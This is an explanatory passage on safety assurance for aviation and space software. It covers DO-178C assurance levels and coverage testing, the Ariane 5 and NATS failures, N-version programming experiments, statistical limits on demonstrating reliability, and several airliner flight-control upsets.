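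Two standards from SAE International, an engineering society, connect this work to the hazard assessment. ARP4761A describes how to carry out the safety analyses, and ARP4754B describes how to develop the aircraft and its systems. Under ARP4754B, a function whose failure could be catastrophic gets development assurance level A. The level is B if the failure could be hazardous, C if major, D if minor, and E if it would have no safety effect. Runaway trim could be catastrophic, so the trim function as a whole gets level A.

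Its parts do not all need level A, however. Since the computer and the monitor must both go wrong for the failure to occur, the manufacturer may develop both to level B, or one to level A and the other to at least level C. This concession also requires the human mistakes made in developing each part to be independent. If two teams work from the same wrong description of how the stabiliser behaves, both programs can go wrong on the same flight, however different their code looks.

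Engineers disagree about how far to guard against programming errors. According to Graydon, some hold that the rule against catastrophic single failures also covers single programming errors. On this view, the aircraft may need dissimilar computers, with different hardware or separately written programs. Others say that dissimilarity isn't always required, or even helpful. Each side can cite the FAA's guidance, which says that errors are not failures but also tells applicants to assess errors that could make several parts fail together. Graydon adds that much of the relevant experience is proprietary, which makes the disagreement hard to settle.

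### What DO-178C requires

Once the software has a level, its developers follow DO-178C, a standard from the American aviation body RTCA that the FAA accepts as a way to comply with its regulations. The standard lists objectives, which are results that developers must demonstrate. For example, they must show that the source code complies with the detailed requirements from which it was written. Higher levels have more objectives and require tests to exercise more of the code.

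| Level | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | Every statement, every decision both ways, and every condition shown to matter |
| B | 69 | Every statement, and every decision both ways |
| C | 62 | Every statement |
| D | 26 | No set amount |
| E | 0 | No set amount |

Most of the objectives concern a chain that runs from the aircraft's requirements down to the code. For pitch trim, a system requirement might be that the motor must stop when the pilot moves the controls against it. The software team turns this into a high-level requirement, such as that the program must remove the motor command within a tenth of a second. A low-level requirement specifies the input, threshold and timing in enough detail for a programmer to write the code directly from it.

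The developers must record each link so that a reviewer can follow it in both directions. The reviewer may find a requirement that nobody has implemented when going down the chain, or code that no requirement calls for when going up. Such code could do something unexpected in flight. At level D the chain is shorter, because the developers need not show that the code matches low-level requirements.

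Some objectives also require independence, meaning that the person who checks a piece of work did not produce it. About thirty objectives require this at level A and about twenty at level B, but only a few do at the lower levels. The Therac-25's code, written mostly by one programmer who explained little of it, would fail both the tracing and the independence objectives at level A.

### The strictest coverage test

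Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. The measure for level A is modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose one line of the program runs the trim motor if "(A and B) or C" is true, where:

- A means that the autopilot is on.
- B means that the aircraft is out of balance.
- C means that the pilot is pressing the trim switch.

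Level C requires only that the tests execute each statement, so a single test in which the motor runs is enough. Level B adds a test in which the motor stays off. If the programmer forgot B and wrote "A or C", the faulty line would still pass a test with the autopilot on and the aircraft out of balance, when the motor should run, and a test with the autopilot off and the switch untouched, when it should stay off.

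For level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the result by itself while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | runs |
| 2 | false | true | false | stays off |
| 3 | true | false | false | stays off |
| 4 | true | false | true | runs |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The line with the missing condition would run the motor in test 3, so the testers would catch the mistake. Trying every combination would take eight tests here, which is manageable, but ten conditions have 1,024 combinations. Modified condition/decision coverage needs as few as eleven tests for ten conditions.

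Full coverage still doesn't prove the line correct. Suppose the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "A and (B or C)". The faulty line passes all four tests, and those tests cover it fully, but the pilot's switch no longer works when the autopilot is off. Testing the switch with the autopilot off would reveal the mistake, and a tester working from a clear requirement would probably include that test. This is why DO-178C has testers start from the requirements and use coverage only to find what they missed.

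Coverage measures cannot reveal a condition that the requirements leave out. If the motor should stop at a certain stabiliser angle but no requirement specifies this, the program contains no such condition for the tests to cover, and the software can meet every level A objective with the hazard still in place.

### Does the rigour address the right problem?

This gap is at the centre of a long dispute. Leveson and her colleague John Thomas argue that flawed requirements are the largest cause of software-related accidents, and that demanding more rigour from programmers does nothing to fix them. They also object to the analysis that sets the assurance levels, because its methods date from an age of mechanical parts and look for failures. Software can connect parts of an aircraft that the fault tree treats as independent, and there is no sound way to estimate how often software will behave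 unsafely. They don't think mathematical proof of the code would solve the problem either, because checking the requirements would take a complete formal model of an aircraft and its crew, which nobody has.

Bloomfield and Rushby agree about where the accidents begin, but they say that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. They add that the methods behind this record are quite elementary, mainly code review, automated code analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. The work is slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to do it.

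The FAA says that development assurance should validate that the requirements are complete and correct. Leveson and Thomas reply that such instructions tend to become generic checklists, with questions such as whether the requirements are complete but no method for answering them. Their argument is stronger, because a reviewer who traces requirements to code line by line cannot find a missing requirement that way.

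The evidence for the verification record is weaker than the confident wording of the claim suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby refer to extensive experience and much data but cite no list of accidents. Graydon reaches much the same view, writing that DO-178C "works … for now" and that software in accidents has usually performed to its specification. These are independent assessments by specialists and carry some weight, but neither is a count of accidents. Graydon also finds that where the specification was wrong, the problem was often in how the software handled faults. In 2020 the rudder of an Airbus A330 oscillated at touchdown, and the fault logic shut down all three of the aircraft's main flight computers.

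Even a complete count of accidents would miss coding errors that a backup or an alert pilot caught in time, many of which only the manufacturer knows about. The count would also depend on where investigators draw the line between a bad requirement and a bad program. Low-level requirements are so detailed that a programmer's misunderstanding can enter a requirement before it reaches the code, and the finished program will then match its specification. A count also couldn't show which of the 71 objectives matter. No airliner flies with casually developed critical flight-control software, so there is nothing to compare with, and backups and trained crews also help prevent accidents.

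The record is still a good reason to keep verification rigorous. Coding errors led to accidents with the Therac-25, whose makers did far less checking, and airliners have largely avoided accidents of that type. But if few or no airliner accidents result from errors that verification could catch, more verification can prevent few or none, and extra effort should go into hazard analysis and validation.

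Leveson and Thomas want new methods for that work. They favour STPA, one of Leveson's own, in which analysts examine every command that a person or computer can give and work out when it would be unsafe. An analyst using it would consider what happens if the trim motor runs for too long, even with every part working. Graydon is more cautious. She groups STPA with the older methods as a guided way of asking "what if", which helps analysts to search a design thoroughly but still relies on their judgement of what is credible. She observes that engineers won't design for a 15-metre tsunami if they don't believe one could happen.

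## Ariane 5 and the limits of backups and testing

A backup protects a system only if it survives whatever disables the main unit. When supposedly independent components fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Two computers running the same program are especially prone to this because they contain the same errors and usually receive the same data at nearly the same moment. Europe lost its first Ariane 5 rocket this way on 4 June 1996.

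### The loss of Flight 501

The rocket flew normally for about half a minute after lift-off, then veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the accident to the inertial reference system, which used gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure the rocket's attitude (the direction it pointed) and movement. The main computer used those measurements to steer the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two inertial units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby, and the main computer would switch to the standby if the active one failed.

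The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Part of it aligned the unit before launch, working out which way was down and which way was north while the rocket stood still. The alignment had no purpose after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

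With times counted from the ignition of the main engine, about seven seconds before lift-off, the failure went as follows:

1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. An internal result of the alignment program, called the horizontal bias, grew with it.
2. The program converted this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. At 36.7 seconds the number in the standby unit was too large, and the conversion raised an exception, a signal that the processor cannot carry out an instruction.
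3. The specification required the unit to report any exception, store a record of it and shut down its processor. The standby unit did so.
4. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same. The main computer had nothing to switch to.
5. The active unit had put diagnostic data on the line. The main computer treated them as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
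6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow. At about 39 seconds it began to break up, and its self-destruct system fired as designed.

The evidence for this sequence is unusually good. Searchers recovered both units near the launch pad with the failure records still in memory, and simulations using the real trajectory reproduced the events.

### Why nobody caught it

Engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables that could overflow in a conversion but protected only four, to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. Ariane 4's trajectory did keep one of these, the horizontal bias, within its limit. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane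 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

The overflow occurred in a calculation that nobody needed, and it did not have to destroy the rocket. The board concluded that the shutdown rule "finally proved fatal". The rule makes sense for a random hardware failure, since a broken unit should stop and let a sound one take over. Here it switched off two working units that could have kept sending their best estimate of the attitude. The board blamed a culture of planning only for random hardware failures and treating software as correct until shown to be faulty. It recommended assuming that software is faulty until shown to be correct.

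The supplier tested the inertial unit rigorously against heat, vibration and other physical conditions, but never with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, so its tests missed the error. It could have fed in artificial accelerometer signals while a turntable rotated the unit, and the board was sure this would have exposed the error. The project also simulated many complete flights with much of the real equipment connected, but it used a software model in place of the inertial units, so these simulations missed the error too.

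The project originally planned to connect the real units but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because the units would already have passed their own tests and partly because the simulator couldn't produce precise enough signals. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought they missed the purpose of a system test, which is to check that the parts work together in the particular application. It would have preferred a less accurate simulation that included the real units. The good record of the Ariane 4 software, like that of the Therac-20, depended on conditions that the new design changed.

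### One flight plan stops two computers

On 28 August 2023, a British air traffic system failed in much the same way. NATS used a program to extract the British part of each flight plan and pass it to controllers. A main computer and a backup, in separate rooms with separate power supplies, ran identical copies of it. The regulator appointed a panel, which reported in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

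At 08:32 the program received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. European processing had added extra waypoints (named points along the route) to the airline's original plan. The program found where the aircraft would enter British airspace and searched for the exit, accepting only a waypoint that also appeared in the original plan. It correctly rejected two candidates, then tried Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. It accepted Deauville because the original plan contained the same code, which there referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program therefore placed the flight's exit from British airspace before its entry. It raised a critical exception and disconnected so that corrupt data would not reach controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan and disconnected too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

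The plan also stayed at the front of the queue, so the system stopped again each time engineers reconnected it. They did not contact the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, until more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer estimates it then found a solution within half an hour. In the meantime, staff entered plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 700 or 800 in a busy period. The outage affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, but nobody reported a safety incident directly caused by it.

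NATS could shut its system down safely because it could hold aircraft on the ground. A rocket half a minute into its flight has no such safe state, so shutting down in response to an exception is much easier to defend for flight plans than for Ariane. The CAA panel still thought that the program should have set aside the problem plan and continued processing the others. NATS replied that the software could not detect whether the problem affected one plan or many.

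Later evidence favours the panel's view. In June 2024, NATS discovered that the original 2018 version of the program contained a check that would have sent the plan to a human and continued processing the rest. The manufacturer omitted this check when it rewrote the software in 2021. NATS had also specified from the start that the program must cope with duplicate waypoints, but the manufacturer left the necessary logic out of the code. So this was a coding error that testing against the requirements should have caught, unlike the Ariane error, where the requirements left out the rocket's trajectory.

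### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The obvious remedy is to give the backup different software. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams each write a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and a voter selects the majority answer. If each of three versions fails once in a thousand uses, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in a million uses.

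*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a simplified missile-defence program, which read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers then ran a million tests on each version. Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of tests.

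More than one version failed in 1,255 of the tests. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 130 such tests. In two tests, eight versions failed at once. The researchers rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

The programmers had not copied from each other, but several had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always after rounding. Different people make mistakes on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others.

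Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985) that if some inputs are harder than others, separately developed programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each team's program has a 10 per cent chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the others. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but they actually do so on 1 per cent of 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or one in ten thousand. In general, the probability that both fail is the square of the average failure probability plus the variance of that probability across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

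Supporters of N-version programming objected that the programmers were inexperienced, that the versions had passed only light acceptance tests, and that the development rules were looser than the method requires. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained of inaccurate statements about their work and stressed that they had examined one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. The objections are good reasons not to apply the experiment's numbers to professional software, but they are much weaker grounds for assuming that failures are independent, because professionals also find some inputs harder than others.

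### What different software buys

The failure counts from the experiment can also be used to estimate how much voting would have helped. On average, a single version failed in about 700 of the million tests, while at least two versions in a group of three failed together in about 37, an improvement of roughly 19 times. If the versions had failed independently, there would have been only about one joint failure, an improvement of more than 600 times. Diversity was therefore well worth having, but a safety calculation that assumed independence would have been wrong by a factor of more than 30.

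Diverse software is most useful against coding errors. A second team working from NATS's specification might well have included the logic for duplicate waypoints. A second team would have been less likely to save Ariane 5, because the specification called for the processor to stop on an exception and did not include the new trajectory. That team might have protected the conversion, but only by being more cautious than the specification required. A backup that works on a different principle can do better, as the Therac-20's hardware circuits did.

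Cost has limited the use of diverse software. NATS told the CAA panel that it uses diverse software in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but that developing, integrating and assuring a second flight-plan program would be expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people have begun generating many versions from one specification. Assuring those versions has not necessarily become cheaper, though. Versions from the same model might also share more mistakes than the students' did, so their independence needs testing too.

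### How much testing a failure rate requires

If nobody can calculate the reliability of a program from its parts, the alternative is to run it and count the failures. Suppose that it fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). Testers who see no failures want to rule out rates of λ or worse, so they choose a T long enough that such a program would have had only a small probability, *a*, of a clean run:

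e^(−λT) = a, which gives T = ln(1/a) / λ

For 95 per cent confidence, *a* is 0.05 and ln(1/a) is almost exactly 3, so showing that failures happen less than once in N hours requires running the program for 3N hours without one. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The airliner target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would require about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years. A thousand computers running day and night would need more than three centuries. The fleet of a thousand aircraft in the previous section would fly only 75 million hours in 25 years, a fortieth of the hours required.

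Even at 50 per cent confidence, the test takes almost 700 million hours. If the program fails once during the test and engineers leave it unchanged, the test time needed for 95 per cent confidence rises from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. If they correct the error, they have a new program, and strictly speaking they have to start counting test hours from zero again.

The formula also holds only if the tests resemble real use and someone would notice a failure. A billion simulated hours on Ariane 4's trajectory would not have revealed the problem with the horizontal bias value on Ariane 5.

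NATS and the manufacturer of its flight-plan system both told the CAA panel that they could not reasonably have foreseen the 2023 failure, and NATS pointed to more than 15 million plans that the system had processed without such a failure. By the rule, 15 million successes show, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one plan in five million will cause one. But NATS handles more than 2.5 million flights in a typical year, so at one plan per flight, the record could not rule out an outage every two years. The record was even weaker evidence about the software in use that day, because the plans processed before 2021 went through a version with the extra check.

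### Why the shortcuts don't work

Diversity seems to offer a way around the three billion hours of testing. Suppose that two versions each fail about once in 30,000 hours. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is about one in a billion. Demonstrating each version's failure rate takes about 90,000 hours of testing, which a hundred computers could complete in less than six weeks.

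That argument relies on the versions failing independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can establish independence for such small failure rates. Testers have to run two versions together to find out how often both fail, and confirming a joint rate of one failure per billion hours again takes three billion hours. Butler and Finelli also thought the informal arguments for independence were too weak to justify assuming it. They concluded that statistical methods cannot measure the reliability of life-critical software, whether it has one version or several.

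Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They also considered good engineering practice and models of how software improves as people correct it, and found that combining these kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to support claims of ultrahigh dependability.

They also calculated how likely a program is to keep running without failure after a failure-free test. Suppose that before the test, every possible failure rate seemed equally likely. After T hours without a failure, high rates are much less plausible than low ones, and the probability density of a rate λ is T·e^(−λT). Multiplying this by e^(−λS), the probability of surviving another S hours at that rate, and integrating over all rates gives the overall probability of surviving those S hours, T / (T + S). So a program that has run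 for 10,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving another 10,000, and about one chance in eleven of surviving another 100,000.

### The same calculation for cars

Cars need far less testing than aircraft to reach a comparable conclusion, because human drivers have fatal crashes much more often than once in a billion hours. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) calculated the test distance for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. The US fatality rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their fatality rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

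A safe car could easily fail this test. If its fatality rate matched that of human drivers, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe would have a 22 per cent chance, and one ten times as safe would have a 74 per cent chance. After a death, the developer can still make its case, but the car must drive more miles.

Developers can test safety claims about more frequent events with less driving. At the rates RAND used, they would need about 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a reported crash. This is one reason studies of current robotaxi fleets rely more on injuries and crashes than on deaths. But injuries and crashes are only indirect evidence about deaths, since an automated car might avoid many small collisions and still occasionally make a serious mistake that a human driver wouldn't.

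### Using what is already known

The even-chance rule leaves out everything the engineers knew before the test. Suppose that careful verification justifies 90 per cent confidence that a program contains no error able to cause a particular failure. A program with no such error will never fail in that way, however long it runs. The remaining 10 per cent is the probability that the program does have such an error, in which case its failure rate is unknown.

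The worst case is a failure rate that gives the program close to a half chance of surviving the T hours of testing and then a half chance of failing in the next T, or a quarter overall. The probability of a clean test is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. After a clean test, the probability of failing in the next T hours is therefore at most about 0.1 × 0.25 / 0.95, or 2.6 per cent. The prior evidence raises the chance of another clean run from 50 per cent to at least 97 per cent. A similar argument gives a bound for a complex component with a simple monitor, which comes up again with neural networks in aircraft.

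This method, known as conservative Bayesian inference, could also reduce the distance that a new self-driving system must cover, if its developer can show that data from an earlier version still apply. It suits airliner software as well, because a new aircraft type enters service with a small fleet, and each year of safe flying provides evidence for operating a larger fleet the next year. But the calculation assumes the 90 per cent figure, so engineers need separate evidence to justify it. If their evidence justified only 50 per cent, the chance of failing in the next T hours could be as high as 17 per cent.

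Ariane 5's engineers had evidence to support confidence in the inertial units before the launch. The units had passed their own tests, the software had flown on Ariane 4, and someone had reasoned that the horizontal bias had a wide margin. If the engineers had expressed their confidence as a number in 1995, they could have chosen a high one in good faith. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board asked that future reviews list every assumption in the code about the values it would receive and compare those assumptions with how the equipment would be used. It also asked that reviews include people from outside the project and examine the substance of the arguments, not just whether someone had completed the checks.

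## Flight computers acting on false data

Ariane 5's inertial units shut down when they detected an error, which left the rocket without the data it needed to steer. Airliners need similar instruments throughout a flight, so designers fit spares and write software that selects which readings to use. In 2005 and 2008, such software passed false readings to the flight controls although correct ones were available. Airbus suspects that corrupted data also caused an upset in 2025.

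The instrument in the first two cases is an air data inertial reference unit. It calculates values such as airspeed and altitude from measurements of the outside air, and measures the aircraft's movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers.

### Malaysia Airlines 124 and the sensor that came back

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 bound for Kuala Lumpur was climbing out of Perth on autopilot. At about 36,500 feet, its nose suddenly rose to about 18 degrees. The aircraft climbed to around 41,000 feet while its speed fell from 270 knots to 158, and the stall warning went off. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The automatic throttle then added thrust, and he had to pull the levers back by hand. When the crew briefly re-engaged the autopilot, the aircraft pitched up again and climbed another 2,000 feet. It flew normally under manual control, and the crew landed at Perth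 about 35 minutes after the upset began.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the upset to the reference unit, which had six accelerometers. The ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) gives this sequence:

1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed. Most failed accelerometers give a reading of zero, but this one gave a high reading. The unit stopped using it and recorded a maintenance message.
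2. The unit restarted every time someone shut down and restarted the aircraft's electrical system. Its software did not check the stored record of failures when it restarted, so it no longer recognised accelerometer 5 as broken. For the time being, the false reading stayed out of the flight control calculations.
3. On the day of the upset, accelerometer 6 failed. The software correctly excluded it, but let accelerometer 5 back into the calculation.
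4. About a second later, the upset began. The unit was sending out false accelerations in all three directions, marked as valid, and the autopilot and the primary flight computer used them.

The unit also calculates ground speed and position from its accelerometers. Both values stayed correct throughout the flight, so the unit had good acceleration data while it was sending bad data to the flight controls.

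### How redundancy hid the failure

The aircraft had flown for four years with a sensor that its own equipment had identified as broken. The unit was built with spare accelerometers, gyroscopes and processors so that airlines could postpone repairs. Johnson and Holloway's *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* uses the case to show how a system that tolerates faults can also hide them from the people who maintain and fly it.

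The pilots received no cockpit message in 2001, because only a second failure in the same group of parts would trigger one. Mechanics could read the maintenance message on a terminal, but it showed only that something inside the unit had failed. A processor failed in November 2004 and a gyroscope in May 2005, but neither failure generated a new message. Airlines did not have to replace the unit until three days after a cockpit message appeared. Boeing told the ATSB that operators who removed it earlier did so "on an economic basis, not a safety basis".

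Boeing based its advice on the assumption that a failed part would stay out of use. Analysts normally assume the same when they build a fault tree, so they treat a failed spare as unavailable. Because of the restart error, the computer could still use this failed spare, which could then cause harm. Replacing the unit at any time in those four years would have prevented the upset.

The masking also left the crew unprepared, because the 777 had no checklist for unreliable airspeed. Boeing's other aircraft had one, but the 777's designers expected the system to discard bad data without the pilots' help. The crew saw simultaneous warnings that the aircraft was flying too fast and too slowly, and didn't know which instruments to believe. They also pressed the switches that disconnect the automatic throttle but left on the separate switches that arm it, so it kept coming back on. Boeing added the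 checklist in December 2006.

Redundancy also limited the damage on this flight, and Johnson and Holloway don't argue against it. The 777 had a secondary reference unit with its own gyroscopes and accelerometers. The primary flight computer compared the two units' outputs and used a middle value for some measurements, which reduced the first pitching movement. Boeing's development tests had suggested that the false outputs this feature guarded against could not occur, and the company considered the feature unnecessary but kept it.

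### Could testing have found it?

The developers had followed the software standard of the time, a predecessor of DO-178C. They tested the unit against its requirements, which did not include a high-reading failure followed by a restart and a second failure. Johnson and Holloway suggest that testers might reasonably have thought the sequence too unlikely to examine in detail.

This sequence of failures was less unusual than it sounds. Restarts were routine, and the manufacturer's records showed four other units in which two accelerometers had failed. Those units gave no false outputs, apparently because none of the sensors had failed with a similarly high reading. A laboratory could also have tested every case of two failures, but only if someone had thought to include the restart. Six accelerometers can fail in 30 ordered pairs. If each can fail high or at zero, and a restart may or may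 not come between the two failures, there are 30 × 4 × 2 = 240 tests. When the manufacturer repaired the software, it tested the unit by failing several parts and then cycling the power.

The error was in the software from the start, but in version 03 other functions happened to suppress its effects. In version 04, released in December 1998, the manufacturer changed those functions to make the unit easier to repair in the workshop, and they no longer suppressed the error. Because the error was still undiscovered, nobody knew that the old functions had been protecting aircraft from it.

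The aircraft was using version 07 at the time of the upset. Four weeks later, the FAA ordered airlines to go back to version 03, which contained the error but also had the functions that suppressed it. Version 08, which removed the error, became available in November.

### Qantas 72 and spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. At 12:40 local time, one of its three reference units began sending brief false values, or spikes, for all its measurements. The autopilot disconnected, and false stall and overspeed warnings began sounding. Two minutes later, the nose dropped abruptly to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet before he brought it back to its assigned height. A second, milder pitch-down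 followed less than three minutes after the first, and the sidestick again had no effect for about two seconds.

The first pitch-down threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), at least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had their seat belts unfastened. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

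The critical false measurement was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Each reference unit supplied its own value, and the flight control computers compared all three. Normally they used the average of the first two. If either of those differed significantly from the other two values, the computers used a previously stored value for 1.2 seconds instead.

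This worked well against a single spike, which would be over before the 1.2 seconds ended. But the computers then went back to current readings, and a second spike at that moment could get into the average. If the true angle was 2 degrees and the faulty unit gave 50, the average of the first two units would be 26 degrees, well beyond the angle at which an airliner's wing stalls. Always taking the middle of the three values would have rejected the faulty unit's spikes whatever their timing, because the other two units were working normally.

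Two protective functions then acted on the false angle. High angle-of-attack protection lowers the nose when the wing comes close to a stall. Anti-pitch-up compensation counters the aircraft's tendency to raise its nose when it flies fast at a high angle of attack. Both commanded the nose down, and their commands added together. This would have helped if the aircraft had been approaching a stall, but it was in level cruise.

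The faulty unit flagged its inertial measurements, such as pitch, as invalid, but sent its air data, including the angle of attack, as valid. Its built-in tests covered almost every expected fault, but none could detect this one in the air data.

### How rare it was, and what nobody could explain

The ATSB called the weakness in the flight control software a design limitation. Airbus had developed the system in 1991 and 1992 using peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations, none of which revealed the weakness. The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. They thought a worse outcome very unlikely and classed the effect as hazardous, not catastrophic. On that basis, they concluded the rate of occurrence was within the certification limit for a hazardous condition, about one in ten million hours.

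One event in 28 million hours is below that limit, but a single event is weak evidence about a rate. The method used for software testing in the previous section gives 95 per cent confidence only that the event happens less than once in about six million hours, so the true rate could have been above the limit. The finding depends even more on the severity class, because the same observed rate would be far above the stricter limit for a catastrophic condition.

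The investigators also worked out how the reference unit had produced many of the spikes. Its processor sometimes labelled one measurement as another, so that an altitude, for example, could be sent out as an angle of attack. They could not determine why this happened. They examined software errors, hardware faults, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, including from a naval radio station near Learmonth, and found each unlikely. They had too little evidence to decide whether the cause was a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip.

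The fault had appeared only three times in more than 128 million hours of operation for that type of unit. Two of those occurrences were in the same unit on the same aircraft, first in September 2006, without causing an upset, and then on the Qantas flight. This fits the investigators' view that a few units had slightly vulnerable hardware that a rare event could disturb. Once the fault started, it lasted until someone turned the unit off. The unit worked normally after a restart, which makes such a fault hard to diagnose on the ground.

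Airbus could protect the aircraft without knowing what triggered the fault. It gave crews a procedure for handling the faulty unit and redesigned how the flight computers process angle-of-attack data, so that spikes from any cause would not produce the same pitch-down.

### JetBlue 1230 and the A320 recall

Much less is known about the third upset. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from the pilots while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating. According to its account, as reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025), the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries. Earlier counts were lower. For example, AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported that 15 people went to hospital. Such a small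 drop can hurt so many people because injuries depend mainly on how suddenly the aircraft moves. The Qantas aircraft had descended only about 150 feet in the two seconds before it responded to its captain.

Suspicion fell on one of the A320's elevator and aileron computers, which move the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, identified the second of these computers as the cause. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a preliminary notice from the French investigation agency BEA, says that the pitch-down probably happened during a switchover between computers and lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

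On 28 November, Airbus warned airlines about the ELAC B, an elevator and aileron computer, running software version L104. The company said that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural strength. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive the same day. It prohibited the computers with L104 and required airlines to replace or modify them before the next flight, but allowed a few flights without passengers to reach a workshop.

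The order affected about 6,000 aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). About two-thirds of them could be fixed by reinstalling the previous software, L103+, which takes about two hours according to *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*, a Greek news report from Reporter.gr. Hundreds of others were expected to need new hardware. Airlines did the work quickly, and FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* soon reported that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting.

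### How strong is the solar radiation explanation?

Neither Airbus's alert to airlines nor its public statement establishes that radiation struck this computer on this flight, although many news reports attributed the upset to the sun. The alert came closest, saying that the investigation had identified a vulnerability to solar flares in computers with L104. The public statement, quoted in Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025), said that intense solar radiation "may corrupt" data the flight controls need.

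The authorities have been more cautious. EASA's stated reason for the current directive, *AD 2026-0134* (2026), is that Airbus's preliminary assessment identified a malfunction of the computer as a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB describes a concern about the design of the computer's software as a possible contributing factor and doesn't mention radiation. The investigation was still open in August 2026, and no finding on the cause has appeared since.

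Older software could protect a computer from the effects of radiation. A particle can flip a bit in a chip's memory whatever program is running, but the program determines what happens next. One version might check a value before using it, or overwrite it within milliseconds, while another might store it and act on it. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, a discussion among safety engineers on the System Safety mailing list, one contributor similarly suggested that a condition added to the new program could be more susceptible to such events than anything in earlier versions. This is an informed guess, because Airbus has not made the program's details public, but EASA does say that a software update introduced the susceptibility.

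The directive was reasonable even without a proven cause. Going back to the old software took most operators a couple of hours per aircraft, and waiting could have led to the loss of an airliner. But a long period without another upset will do little to confirm the explanation, because only one upset led to the recall.

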